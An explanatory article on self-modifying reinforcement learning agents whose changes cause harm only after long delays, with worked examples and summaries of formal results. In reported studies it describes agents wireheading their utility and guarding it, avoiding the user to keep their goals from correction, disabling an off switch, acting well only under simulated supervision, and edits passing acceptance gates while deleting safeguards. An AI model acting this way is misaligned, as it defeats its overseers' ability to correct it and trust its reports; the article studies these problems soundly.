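# Self-modification by reinforcement learning agents: harms that appear only after long delays

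## What a delayed harm from self-modification is

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn it a numerical reward. Most agents learn only about the world outside them, but some can also modify themselves by changing their own code, parameters, learning rule, memory or objective. A delayed harm is a loss that such a self-modification causes only after a period in which it was harmless or beneficial. For example, an agent that tries a change for a week and keeps it because reward went up would miss a loss that starts in the second month.

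Systems that change themselves on this kind of evidence already exist. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) traces them back to the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite is useful. The Gödel machine's successors run the new version to see how it performs instead of requiring a proof. Gödel Agent, for instance, uses a large language model to rewrite its own logic. Running the new version is a good way to catch a change that fails immediately.

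### The reinforcement learning loop

At each step, the agent is in some situation, called its state. It takes an action, and the environment returns a new state and a reward, which is a single number. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. For a warehouse robot, the state might be its position and battery charge, the actions might be the directions it can drive, and the reward might be one point per parcel delivered.

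The value of a policy is the total reward the agent can expect from following it. Usually later rewards count for less. A discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward's weight for every step that it lies in the future, so that the agent maximizes

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away keeps about 37 per cent of its weight. The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), roughly measures how far ahead rewards still matter to the objective. It is 100 steps for γ = 0.99 and 10,000 for γ = 0.9999.

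Nothing in this loop can overwrite the agent. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments for learning agents, describes this separation of agent and environment as an assumption found throughout the field. It is built into AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, which weighs every computable environment and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game. The player watches the screen and presses buttons, and nothing in the game overwrites the player. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, call this player Alexei and contrast him with Emmy, who lives inside the world she acts on and is made of the same material. Of the two, only Emmy can improve herself or do herself a delayed harm.

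### What an agent can change in itself

*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) lists five things a self-modifying agent can alter: the range of hypotheses it can represent, the algorithm that updates them, the rule that decides which self-edits to accept, its memory, and the interface through which it receives reward. In a working program, all five consist of code and stored numbers, such as the parameters that training adjusts, so an agent with write access to its own files can change any of them.

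An agent's hardware can also be changed. In a thesis on environments that can change an agent's sensors, actuators and learning function, Luke Harold Miles gives the examples of a household robot that gains and loses parts and a software agent that meets computer viruses. Orseau and Ring (2012) point out in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* that a real agent's memory is also part of its environment, so the environment can rewrite it.

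The virus case shows why it helps to distinguish deliberate modifications from accidental ones. A modification is deliberate if the agent chooses it for its effect on itself, and accidental if it is a side effect of an action chosen for another reason, such as visiting an infected computer. One of the gridworlds contains a gold coin worth 50 points and a glass of whisky. Drinking the whisky raises the agent's exploration rate to 0.9, so most of its moves become random and it takes far longer to reach the coin. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) identifies Q-learning, a standard algorithm, as unable to predict how a self-modification will affect its future policy. Q-learning scores each action as if the agent will act optimally from the next step on, which the agent can't do after drinking the whisky.

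Delayed harm mostly falls between deliberate and accidental self-modification. The agent adopts a speed-up on purpose but does not intend the failure at step 10,001. If the change itself was accidental, the agent may also have no record of when it happened and no saved copy from before.

### A numerical example

A self-modification is harmful if the agent earns less reward than it would have earned without the change. If the environment becomes harder and reward falls, the modification has caused harm only if the unmodified agent would have done better.

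Suppose an unmodified agent earns a reward of 1 per step. It can adopt a modification that earns 1.1 per step for a delay of D = 10,000 steps and 0 per step after that. In the reversible case, a rollback, which restores a saved earlier version of the agent, returns the reward to 1 per step, while in the irreversible case nothing can restore it. The table gives the total undiscounted reward, with a rollback 100 steps after the harm begins.

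| Steps since adoption | Unmodified | Modified, irreversible | Modified, then rolled back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 11,000 | 11,000 |
| 11,000 | 11,000 | 11,000 | 11,900 |
| 20,000 | 20,000 | 11,000 | 20,900 |

The change earns a surplus of 1,000 before it fails. In the irreversible version, that surplus is gone by step 11,000, and the agent then falls behind by 1 for every further step it would have lived. In the reversible version, the agent comes out ahead if it rolls back the change within 1,000 steps of the start of the harm. So whether a modification with a delayed harm is a mistake depends on whether the agent can undo it, how soon it does so, and how much weight its discount factor gives to step 10,001.

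### Four forms of delayed harm

A reversible loss lasts until the agent undoes the change, but the rollback must also remove everything the change produced. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, cites work on agents that store skills and build new ones from them. In such agents, deleting the record from which a harmful skill came can leave the skills derived from it in place. An agent could therefore restore what it takes to be its earlier version and still have the defect.

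An irreversible loss is a trap, an action or state from which the agent can never recover the value it had before. Traps are a problem for learners in general, since the surest way to find out what an action does is to take it. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) concludes that an agent guaranteed to approach the best possible reward in every computable environment must keep exploring, and that, under a condition on the true environment, this exploration eventually destroys or disables it. A self-modification is a trap when it damages the agent itself in a way the agent can never recover from.

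The remaining two forms damage the agent's ability to correct problems. One makes it less able to learn. A learner picks a predictor from a family of possible ones. If the family is small relative to the data, a predictor that has done well so far will probably do well on new cases. If the family is vast, some member will fit any past data, so a good fit is no evidence that it will do well on new cases. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) examines when a series of self-changes, each sensible on the limited evidence at hand, carries the learner into a family too large for its data. It concludes that learning stays possible as long as there is a bound on the capacity of everything the agent can reach by modifying itself. An agent past that bound may still do very well on the tests it can see. In the numerical example, the tasks might change after 10,000 steps, and the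 modified agent would be unable to learn the new ones, though the old agent could have.

The other is damage to whatever would have detected the loss. According to the survey, when agents modify their evaluators, a reported gain may come from the changed test rather than from better behaviour. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes how this can compound. An agent with a flawed way of judging its new skills stores some that pass its tests but fail in use, and these then shape the skills it writes next. In the example, such a modification would cause true income to drop to 0 at step 10,001 while the agent's log kept recording 1.1. Rollback would still work, but the agent would have no reason to use it, so this looks like the worst of the four, at least among the harms that an agent could in principle repair.

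### What sets the harm off

Some harms appear only after a modification has run for a certain number of steps. For example, if a modification stores its step count in four decimal digits, the count returns to 0 on the step after 9,999, and whatever depended on it breaks. Because this delay is fixed, a shorter trial will never show the failure, however often the agent repeats it from the start.

Other harms build up. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* describes a skill library that grows without anyone pruning it. Old, redundant and conflicting skills pile up, retrieval gets worse, and the agent may pick an obsolete skill over a better one. The delay depends more on use than on time, so a busy agent reaches the harm sooner, and its performance may decline slowly before then.

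A third trigger is a rare event, which makes the length of the delay random. If the event has a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring at each step, the average wait is 10,000 steps, as in the example, but a trial of 1,000 steps has nearly a 10 per cent chance of including it. A tester who suspects which event is the trigger can also stage it.

*Masked Erosion* (2026) produced a harm of this last kind experimentally. Its self-improving agents worked in two environments, each with one possible harm and four written safeguards against it. Every change had to pass an acceptance gate, a test that determines whether an edit is kept. In most runs, the experimenters planted one safeguard deletion per generation. As long as another safeguard still worked, the deletion had no visible effect, so the gate's decision depended only on task success. Auditing for actual harm kept the agents from being exposed,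 but they still lost their reserve layers of protection. The harm came when a weaker model that needed the missing layers took over. The experiment shows that a gate can work as designed, on accurate measurements, and still accept damaging edits. The setting is artificial, however, and the paper does not estimate how often such erosion happens in deployed systems.

### The problem in three parts

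The test window, m, is the number of steps for which the agent tries a modification before deciding whether to keep it. In the example, any m up to 10,000 gives the same result.

The harm lies beyond the test window because D is at least as large as m. At first, the change increases reward by 10 per cent at every step, but a sound modification that earns 1.1 per step forever would produce an identical record for the first 10,000 steps. A black-box test, which looks only at behaviour and reward, therefore cannot tell the two apart within that time. To distinguish them, the agent has to know something about how they work, for example that one contains a four-digit counter, or that some quantity it can already measure tends to change before this sort of failure.

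An agent would avoid delayed harms if it refused every change whose effects it cannot observe in full. But it would then also refuse the harmless twin, and lose 0.1 reward per step for the rest of its life.

### Where the problem comes from

No single text seems to have been the first to state this whole problem, but Rob Bensinger's *The Problem with AIXI* (2014) comes closest among the early ones. It is a post on the forum LessWrong, written as a dialogue between Bensinger and Xia, an invented defender of AIXI. Xia proposes to teach AIXI about its own hardware through a long series of barely safe modifications, with small punishments as it nears a dangerous one. Bensinger answers that "some dangers give no experiential warning until it's too late", and that this training covers only the hazards the programmers foresaw. He adds that punishing AIXI for tampering with its memory will achieve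 little if the tampering makes AIXI forget what it did. This is a clear early example of self-modification damaging the part of the agent that would notice the damage.

Bensinger's main example, though, is a cliff, where the fall kills at once and stepping off doesn't look like an improvement beforehand. A commenter on the post, dankane, comes closer to a delayed harm by suggesting that AIXI could make a trivial change to its own computer when little is at stake, observe the result, and then move on to real upgrades. Bensinger replies that AIXI would still not expect any modification unlike those it had already experienced, because its hypotheses can't represent it as a physical thing. Neither considers a change that passes its trial and fails much later.

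Other works address the third part of the problem, the need to know how a change works. A comment under the LessWrong post *Failures of an Embodied AIXI* predicts that an agent without a good model of self-modification would replace itself with a successor that does nothing useful, and extends this prediction to every agent that starts without detailed information about its environment. *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* argues that an agent cannot use its present resources to compute what it would compute with greater ones, so it should learn a model of itself and use that to judge improvements. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) concludes that any agent with a chance of modifying itself must be able to predict the consequences. Its proofs assume that the agent already knows these consequences, and it names learning them as the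 next step. A year later, *AI Safety Gridworlds* still described modifications whose consequences are unknown at the start as mostly unexplored.

*Masked Erosion* combines all three parts for the special case of written safeguards. The damage appears only after the gate's decision, and task success counts in the edit's favor. The paper recommends judging an edit by which protections remain as well as by its outcomes.

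## Whether the agent's objective counts the later loss

Evidence that a modification will fail is useful to an agent only if the failure would count against the modification under the agent's objective. An agent that discounts the future steeply could know for certain that a modification will cause its reward to drop to 0 at step 10,001 and still be right, by its own objective, to adopt it. No test would change that decision, because the agent isn't missing any information.

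### Discounting the loss

In the numerical example, the unmodified agent's income of 1 per step has a discounted value of 1/(1 − γ), while the modified agent's 1.1 per step for D steps is worth 1.1 × (1 − γ^D)/(1 − γ). So the irreversible modification is worse only if

1.1 × (1 − γ^D) < 1

For D = 10,000, this requires γ to be above about 0.99976, or an effective horizon above about 4,170 steps. The table compares the two values at different horizons.

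| Effective horizon | Unmodified | Modified, irreversible | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 110 | Adopt |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,100 | Adopt |
| 4,170 | 4,170 | 4,170 | Either |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 6,950 | Refuse |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 10,470 | Refuse |

At a horizon of 1,000 steps, a permanent income of 1 per step starting at step 10,001 is worth about 0.045 at the time of the decision, so the agent gives it up for a surplus worth 100.

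The threshold grows in proportion to the delay, so an agent would need a horizon above roughly 417,000 steps to refuse a similar change that fails after a million steps. It also grows with the initial gain. If the original modification doubled the agent's reward instead of raising it by 10 per cent, the threshold would be about 14,400 steps.

If the agent rolls the change back after 100 steps of harm, adopting it produces a net gain at any discount factor. Discounting gives the agent more time to roll back and still gain overall. At a horizon of 10,000 steps, it has about 1,885 steps from the start of the harm, compared with 1,000 without discounting.

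*Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) studies this kind of threshold in general. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1. The paper defines the Blackwell discount factor as the point above which any policy that is optimal for the discounted objective is also Blackwell optimal. It proves that this point exists in every finite Markov decision process, the standard model of the reinforcement learning loop. If the agent's only choice is whether to adopt the irreversible change, the example's threshold of 0.99976 is this point, and an agent with a higher discount factor would make the same decision however much more patient it became. But the threshold depends on D, so an agent that doesn't know about the delay can't calculate the threshold.

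An agent can also make a choice that is correct under its own objective but not under its designer's. A designer who wants a warehouse robot to work for years might still train it with γ = 0.999, because a short horizon makes learning easier. The robot would then correctly accept a change that the designer would reject.

### A button that costs 10 in the next episode

With a discount factor of 0, only the present reward counts. *Open Problems with Myopia*, a forum post, illustrates this with a button. An agent that presses it receives +1 in the current episode (one run of the task) and −10 in the next. A myopic agent, which gives no weight to later episodes, presses the button every time. From the second episode on, it earns −9 per episode, when it could have earned 0 by never pressing. If the agent weighted the next episode's reward by a discount factor γ, it would press only when 1 − 10γ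 is positive, so any discount factor above 0.1 would stop it.

The post treats pressing the button as the desired behaviour. The worry is that an agent will behave well in training in order to get something later, and an agent that never trades present reward for future reward would seem to have no motive to do this. Ignoring reward beyond its horizon would make such an agent safe in this respect, but it also makes the agent accept every modification whose harm begins after that horizon.

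Even so, a myopic agent may not press the button. In one variant in the post, pressing the button makes the agent lose 10 at every time step after the 1,000th. An agent unsure of the current time might already be losing this amount, and if it thinks the chance of being past step 1,000 is above 10 per cent, its expected loss now exceeds the gain of 1. The agent might also reason that its earlier selves think as it does, so if it presses, they probably pressed too.

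Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested a similar choice in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. Their agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting raises the current reward by 1/2 and lowers the next one by 1, so constant defection averages −1/2 per step and constant cooperation averages 0. With a discount factor of 0 and a basic learning algorithm, agents almost always learned to defect, as expected. The researchers then added population-based training, an outer loop that regularly replaces the worst-scoring 20 per cent of agents with copies of the best. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate, even though their discount factor was still 0.

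Q-learning sometimes did the same without any outer loop. In three of five runs, the agent cooperated about 80 to 90 per cent of the time. It usually repeated its last move, so most of its experience of cooperating came just after it had cooperated, when rewards were higher. This made cooperation look better than it was for a myopic agent.

The discount factor in the code does not by itself determine how far ahead a system effectively optimizes. In a self-modifying agent, the rule that keeps or rejects modifications is itself an outer loop, and it can shorten or lengthen the horizon. In the example, an agent with γ = 0.9999 that keeps whatever earned the most reward over a 1,000-step test window would adopt the modification, even though refusing it scores about 3,050 higher under the agent's stated objective.

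Designers can also make an agent myopic and have an overseer supply the foresight. *MONA* (2025) trains an agent on its immediate reward plus an approval score, which is the overseer's estimate of how much an action improves future prospects. This is meant to stop the agent from learning multi-step strategies for exploiting its reward. An overseer who knew about the button's penalty could lower the approval for pressing it by more than 1, and the agent would not press it. The agent's objective therefore counts a delayed loss only if the overseer expects it.

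### Three ways to value a self-modification

A patient agent can still modify itself harmfully if it predicts the wrong future or evaluates that future by the wrong standard. Tom Everitt, Daniel Filan, Mayank Daswani and Marcus Hutter formalized both mistakes in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. In their model, every action combines something the agent does in the world with a choice of the policy or utility function it will have at the next step. A utility function assigns a number between 0 and 1 to the history so far, and reward is a special case. Ordinary learning does not count as self-modification in this model. A Q-learning agent's response to a given state changes over time, but the agent follows the same rule from histories to actions throughout.

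Suppose an agent with policy π and utility function u takes an action that replaces them with π′ and u′, and let h′ be the history one step later. The three agents value the action as follows, where E is the expected value and V is the value of the future from h′ onwards, calculated in the same way.

| Agent | Value of the action | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | E[u′(h′) + γV(h′, π)] | Caring only about survival |
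| Ignorant | E[u(h′) + γV(h′, π)] | Damaging itself |
| Realistic | E[u(h′) + γV(h′, π′)] | Resisting modification |

A hedonistic agent scores the future with whatever utility function it will have by then. In the paper's example, an agent plays chess through a text interface with a bug that lets it set its own utility to 1 whatever happens. The theorem for this agent shows that always making this change is optimal, since it secures the maximum value of 1/(1 − γ). The agent can then stop playing chess and just make sure that nobody changes its utility function back. If a modification made the agent's evaluator keep recording a high reward after real income had stopped, a hedonistic agent would count the recorded reward, so the loss would never enter its objective, whatever the discount factor.

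An ignorant agent uses its current utility function but predicts that its current policy will continue. A theorem states that two policies have equal value to this agent if they do the same things in the world and differ only in a self-modification, so the agent is indifferent between them. In the example, with a horizon of 10,000 steps, it assigns 10,000 to adopting the change and 10,000 to refusing it. Neither value includes the extra 0.1 per step or the collapse, and the agent may adopt the change because of how it breaks ties.

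A realistic agent predicts what the new policy will do and evaluates the result with its current utility function. It values adopting the change at 6,950 and refuses. The chess agent would also keep its utility function, because a successor that is satisfied with every position would win fewer games. By the theorem, if the initial policy maximizes the realistic value, every policy the agent later installs is also optimal under the original utility function.

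The proof goes step by step, assuming at each step that the agent has acted optimally so far. If a successor would do worse than the present policy after some possible observation, installing it has a lower value than keeping the present policy, so an optimal agent does not install it. The result covers only situations that the agent can reach, so a successor may still contain terrible instructions for a situation that never arises.

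The theorem makes strong assumptions. The agent must know what each modification will do and optimize perfectly. Its utility function and its beliefs about what it will observe can depend on modifications only through the actions they lead to, which rules out a modification that corrupts the agent's sensors. The model also assumes that thinking takes no time or resources, so an agent that already acts optimally gains nothing from a faster program. Only agents whose current policy isn't optimal have a reason to adopt the change in the example, and the theorem doesn't apply to them.

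A realistic agent that explores occasionally may expect to get more reward without exploring, so it may remove its own exploration and then keep a wrong picture of the world. One that is supposed to learn its goals over time may modify itself so that it no longer learns. Both changes look good by the agent's present beliefs and utility function but could cause a loss much later, so an agent that takes the future into account can still cause itself delayed harm.

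An agent that counts the later loss may also resist correction. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) divides agents that judge the future by their current reward function into those that consider later changes to that function and those that ignore them. In one of its examples, the optimal agent that considers these changes avoids the user and the stored parameters of its reward function to keep its current goal from being changed.

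### What common learning algorithms leave out

In practice, designers usually choose a learning algorithm, not a value function. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, worked out what several algorithms do when something changes the agent's actions. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the agent always carries out the action its policy selects. Langlois and Everitt added a function that gives the probability that each action is carried out, given the policy and the current state, so that a supervisor, a worn-out motor or a drink of whisky can change what the agent does.

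Three of the algorithms keep a table of estimates Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s. After each step, they move the estimate towards

r + γQ(s′, a′)

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state and a′ is an action in that state. They differ in how they pick a′:

- Q-learning takes the action with the highest estimate.
- Virtual Sarsa draws an action from the agent's policy.
- Empirical Sarsa takes the action that the agent actually carries out.

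The first two rules do not account for interference with the agent's actions. Langlois and Everitt prove that both converge to the policy that would be best if every chosen action went through, provided that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. Virtual Sarsa must also become greedy over time. Empirical Sarsa accounts for interference with later actions but picks the current one as if nothing could interfere with it, and in some environments it has no solution to converge to. They also studied evolution strategies, which try out whole policies and keep those with a high total reward, so anything that affects reward, including changes to the agent's own behaviour, affects which policies are kept.

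They tested the four algorithms on a smaller version of the whisky environment, in which drunken moves tend to lead away from the goal. After 100 million training steps, Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa typically went for the whisky, while Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies avoided it. *AI Safety Gridworlds* had attributed a similar difference to whether an algorithm learns from the policy it is following. That explanation fails because Virtual Sarsa learns this way and still typically went for the whisky. The difference depends on whether the estimate uses the actions the agent will actually take.

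Suppose the failure at step 10,001 were that the agent stopped carrying out the actions it chose. A converged Q-learning agent with a horizon of 10,000 steps would value the modification at 11,000, as if it gave a reward of 1.1 per step forever, and would adopt it. Lengthening the horizon would only increase the error.

Accounting for interference can also lead an agent to evade supervision. In another environment, a supervisor can interrupt the agent unless it first disables its off switch. The algorithms that avoided the whisky disabled the switch, while those that drank it did not. In a third environment, a supervisor runs the agent's policy in a simulation before letting it exploit a flaw in the real task. Evolution strategies found a policy that did the simulated task as intended and exploited the flaw in the real one. A designer can sometimes get an agent to avoid the whisky without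 evading supervision by treating the whisky's effect as part of the environment. If the Q-learning agent records the move it chose instead of the move it made, it learns that moves lead to worse places after drinking.

These agents learned over many episodes, so they could ruin one and start again, but an agent considering an irreversible change to itself has only one attempt. Even an agent using Empirical Sarsa would learn of the loss only after it happened, unless it had a self-model that could predict the loss.

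### When the agent falls short of perfect rationality

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, examined how the realistic agent's guarantee changes when the agent is slightly imperfect. They measured the loss from the viewpoint of a later step t, without discounting it back to the start. Since utility lies between 0 and 1, the most an agent can lose is 1/(1 − γ). The table gives their bounds for four imperfections and the size of each bound at γ = 0.999, where the maximum loss is 1,000. For the impatient agent, γ* is the correct discount factor, k is the number of steps after which the agent gives a reward half its weight, and the formula is an approximation for γ close to 1.

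| Imperfection | Bound on the loss | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses actions up to ε worse than the best | The smaller of ε/γ^(t−1) and 1/(1 − γ) | ε = 1: 149 at step 5,001, and 1,000 from about step 6,905 |
| Utility function wrong by up to ε | 2ε/(1 − γ) | ε = 0.01: 20 |
| Probabilities of observations wrong by up to ε | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | ε = 0.0001: 182 |
| Discount factor too low | (2γ*^k − 1)/(1 − γ*) | γ* = 0.9999: 8,660 out of 10,000 |

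An agent with discount factor γ counts a loss of δ at step t as γ^(t−1) × δ when it makes its initial choice. If it tolerates any shortfall up to ε, it tolerates a loss at step t of up to ε/γ^(t−1). This limit grows exponentially with t until it reaches the largest possible loss. A fixed policy that comes within ε of the best in every situation stays that close, but a self-modifying agent can hand over to successors that looked good enough only when judged from the first step.

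Tětek and colleagues construct a case of delayed harm that reaches the bound, up to a factor of γ. Each policy installs the next one in a long series. The early policies all take the good action, which earns a reward of 1, and those from a certain step onwards all take the bad action, which earns 0. With γ = 0.999, a tolerance of 0.045 allows the collapse to begin after 10,000 steps, because the reward lost from then on has a discounted value of only 0.045 at the start. With γ = 0.9999, the tolerance would have to be about 3,680 for the collapse to begin at the same step. A short horizon therefore makes an agent vulnerable to small errors of judgment as well as to deliberately trading later reward for earlier reward.

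The bound holds on average over what the agent observes. The agent can still lose nearly everything much sooner if the observation that triggers the loss is rare enough to keep the expected shortfall below ε.

The other three imperfections don't compound because the agent still optimizes perfectly, only with slightly wrong knowledge. It never installs a successor that is worse by its own calculations, and its successors make the same mistake it does. The loss is constant but can still be large. If the agent's probabilities are wrong by 0.001 per step, the bound on the loss is already 999.5 out of 1,000, so the guarantee rules out almost nothing. The impatient agent does worst when it must choose between full reward for the first 693 steps and full reward for all later steps. At γ = 0.999, the two are worth about the same, while at γ* = 0.9999 the later reward is worth nearly 14 times as much.

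When ε = 0, the first bound reduces to the realistic agent's guarantee, with a shorter proof. Tětek and colleagues say that the guarantee holds with probability 1 rather than in every history, but the two are equivalent if every observation has a nonzero probability, as the original model requires.

How worrying the exponential bound is again depends on the standard used. The agent never loses more than ε as measured by the discounted objective at the start. Tětek and colleagues argue that the deterioration matters if people care about the distant future and have used discounting only because optimizing over long periods takes too much computation. Their bounds describe the worst case for an agent that can make any change to itself and that nobody corrects. The researchers do not claim that every imperfect agent would do this badly.

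None of the four imperfections quite fits an agent that adopts a program without knowing that the program contains a four-digit counter. In the model, an agent knows what a policy will do when it installs it, and the wrong probabilities concern only the environment. The closest imperfection is a large error in choosing actions. Over a horizon of 10,000 steps, adopting the change loses about 3,050 out of 10,000, so a bound for agents with small errors offers no protection. A patient, realistic agent would refuse the modification if it expected the failure, but its objective gives it no reason to expect it.

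## What a test of limited length can show

An agent can test whether a modification will fail by running it for a while. A black-box test of m steps reveals any harm that lowers reward within those steps. Any conclusion about later steps also depends on what the agent already knows about how modifications fail.

### Two modifications with the same record

In the numerical example, the modification that fails has the same record for the first 10,000 steps as one that is sound. Such a pair exists for a test of any length m. Modification A is sound and earns 1.1 per step forever. Modification B is the same program with a step counter and one extra instruction, which stops the agent from earning anything after step D, where D is greater than m. A decision rule that uses only the test record must treat A and B alike, so it either wrongly accepts B or wrongly rejects A.

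A test of the same length can't tell A from B even if the tester chooses each input in light of the results so far. The first input is the same for both, so the first result is the same, so the second input is the same, and so on up to step m. Deciding at random doesn't help either. A rule that accepts a clean record with probability q is wrong about B with probability q and about A with probability 1 − q. These add up to 1, so the rule is wrong at least half the time on one of them. A long enough test would catch B, but it would still miss a version of B with a longer delay.

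Edward Moore proved in 1956 that for any machine and any experiment on it, some other machine would give the same results in that experiment and different results in another. *Black Box Checking* (Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis, 1999) avoids this limit by assuming that the machine is deterministic, that the tester can always reset it, and that it has at most n internal states. Testing can then settle whether the machine ever reaches a deadlock, a state in which it accepts no further input, but the amount of testing needed grows exponentially with n.

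Their proof uses a combination lock, a machine with n states that moves forward one state for each correct input, goes back to an earlier state after a wrong one, and deadlocks only after n − 1 correct inputs in a row. With p possible inputs, there are pⁿ⁻¹ combinations, and a test with fewer steps than that leaves at least one untried. A harmless machine and a lock with the untried combination would have given identical results. With two possible inputs and 50 states, trying every combination takes at least 563 trillion steps or so, although someone who knew the combination could reach the deadlock in 49.

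A modification that takes no input and only counts steps is far easier to test. A deterministic machine with n states and no inputs must return to an earlier state within n steps, and from then on it repeats itself. If it hasn't failed by then, it never will. A tester who knew that the modification's only memory was a four-digit counter could stop after a little more than 10,000 steps. But a single 64-bit number has about 18 quintillion possible values, and any real agent stores much more than 64 bits.

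### Traps and the two buttons

Learning theory has a result with the same structure. The theory measures an agent by its regret, which is the reward it loses compared with an agent that knew the environment from the start. An agent counts as learning a class of environments if, in each of them, its regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, so that its average regret per step shrinks towards zero.

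Vanessa Kosoy, who studies mathematical theories of intelligent agents, gives the example of a panel with two buttons. One sends you to Heaven and the other to Hell, and you can find out which is which only by pressing one. If you don't choose within a minute, you go to Hell. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) formalizes a similar example. In one environment, action a earns a reward of 1 and action b leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. In the other environment, the two actions are swapped. Since the agent has no evidence before it acts, its regret must grow in proportion to time in at least one environment. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses such a pair to show that no algorithm can learn all environments.

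Adopting a modification that cannot be undone is like pressing one of the buttons. Suppose the agent has a candidate that might be A or an irreversible B with a delay of 10,000 steps. Over a million steps, refusing A forgoes 100,000 units of reward, while adopting B loses 989,000. Both losses grow in proportion to the agent's lifetime. The agent learns nothing about which candidate it has by waiting before adoption, or from the first 10,000 steps afterward, when B earns extra reward on every step. The delay makes this problem harder than the one with the buttons, where an agent with an undo key would know at once if it needed to use it.

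*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) sorts the assumptions that researchers use to avoid the two-button problem. The most common is that the agent can recover from every error. Some researchers treat every error as recoverable by comparing the agent only with the best it could still do from its current position. By this measure, an agent that has gone to Hell is doing perfectly well. Kosoy points out that algorithms designed to do well by this measure across sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

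Assuming that the agent can recover is also demanding. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) requires the share of future reward lost in recovering from mistakes to shrink over time. If the agent's horizon keeps growing, a fixed recovery time meets this condition because it takes up less and less of the horizon. With a fixed discount factor, the horizon never grows, so recovery must become faster, and a rollback that always loses 100 steps of reward would not qualify. A growing horizon causes a different problem. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) proves its result for an agent with a bounded horizon and conjectures that the result fails without the bound, since distant events might start to matter to the agent faster than it can learn about slow processes.

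Even in an environment without traps, an agent may take a very long time to succeed. Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) describes a game in which an agent enters a password one digit at a time and learns only after the last digit whether the password was right. If it was wrong, the agent starts over. No mistake is permanent, but the expected time to find the password grows exponentially with its length, as in the combination lock.

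An agent can also avoid traps by asking for help. Kosoy's agent can hand any decision to an advisor who never enters a trap and has at least a small chance of choosing the best action. The agent acts alone only if, under every hypothesis it still considers, the advisor might have taken the same action. Its regret is then at most of order (1 − γ)^(−3/4), and the number of decisions it hands over is of order (1 − γ)^(−1/4). For γ = 0.9999, this gives a regret of 1,000 out of a possible 10,000 and 10 decisions handed over, before multiplying by constants that may be large. Plaut and colleagues prove a comparable result for environments with infinitely many states. Their agent approaches the performance of a mentor while asking less and less often, provided that what it learns in one state applies to similar ones.

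The helper must then be the one to recognize delayed harms. An advisor who approves B because it passed a 1,000-step test would not satisfy Kosoy's condition. Plaut and colleagues' agent would have no regret if it followed a mentor in adopting B, because its regret is measured against the mentor's reward. That agent might also mistakenly extend a mentor's approval of A to B, because the two differ by a single instruction.

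*Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) uses no mentor. Its agent can abstain from risky actions, and its regret grows more slowly than time as long as its inputs keep coming from the same distribution. But the paper studies a bandit problem, in which the reward for each action arrives immediately. An agent that abstains when an action looks unfamiliar would have no comparable warning about a change that has just worked 1,000 times, even if that change causes harm later.

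Kosoy's 2018 research agenda classes the dangers of self-modification as traps, and in the discussion under it, Kosoy and a commenter disagree about how people avoid traps. Kosoy suggests that humanity may have avoided them largely because it lives in a favourable environment, where a small group can hardly ruin everything. The commenter replies that people avoid traps by thinking, and that nobody has to start a nuclear war to learn what it would do. The commenter's explanation looks more useful for self-modification, because a program that can edit its own code can ruin itself with one bad line, and a favourable environment wouldn't protect it.

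Kosoy also observes that the trap disappears if a fair coin inside the environment decides which button leads to Heaven. There is then only one environment, and even an agent that knew all its rules could do no better than guess. An agent can likewise treat defects as chance events with a known frequency. A clean test then has a definite value, although the agent still doesn't know whether its candidate is A or B.

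### The value of a clean test when delays follow a known distribution

Suppose that 10 per cent of modifications are defective and that the delay of a defective one is log-uniform between 1 and 1,000,000 steps. This means that each tenfold range is equally likely, so the delay is as likely to lie between 10 and 100 steps as between 100,000 and 1,000,000. The probability that a defective modification passes a test of m steps is

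S(m) = 1 − log₁₀(m)/6

By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, the chance that a modification is defective after a clean test is

0.1 × S(m) / (0.9 + 0.1 × S(m))

For m = 1,000, half the defective modifications pass, and the result is 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3 per cent.

| Test window | Defects caught | Chance of a defect after a clean test |
|---|---|---|
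| 1 | 0% | 10% |
| 10 | 17% | 8.5% |
| 100 | 33% | 6.9% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 5.3% |
| 10,000 | 67% | 3.6% |
| 100,000 | 83% | 1.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 100% | 0% |

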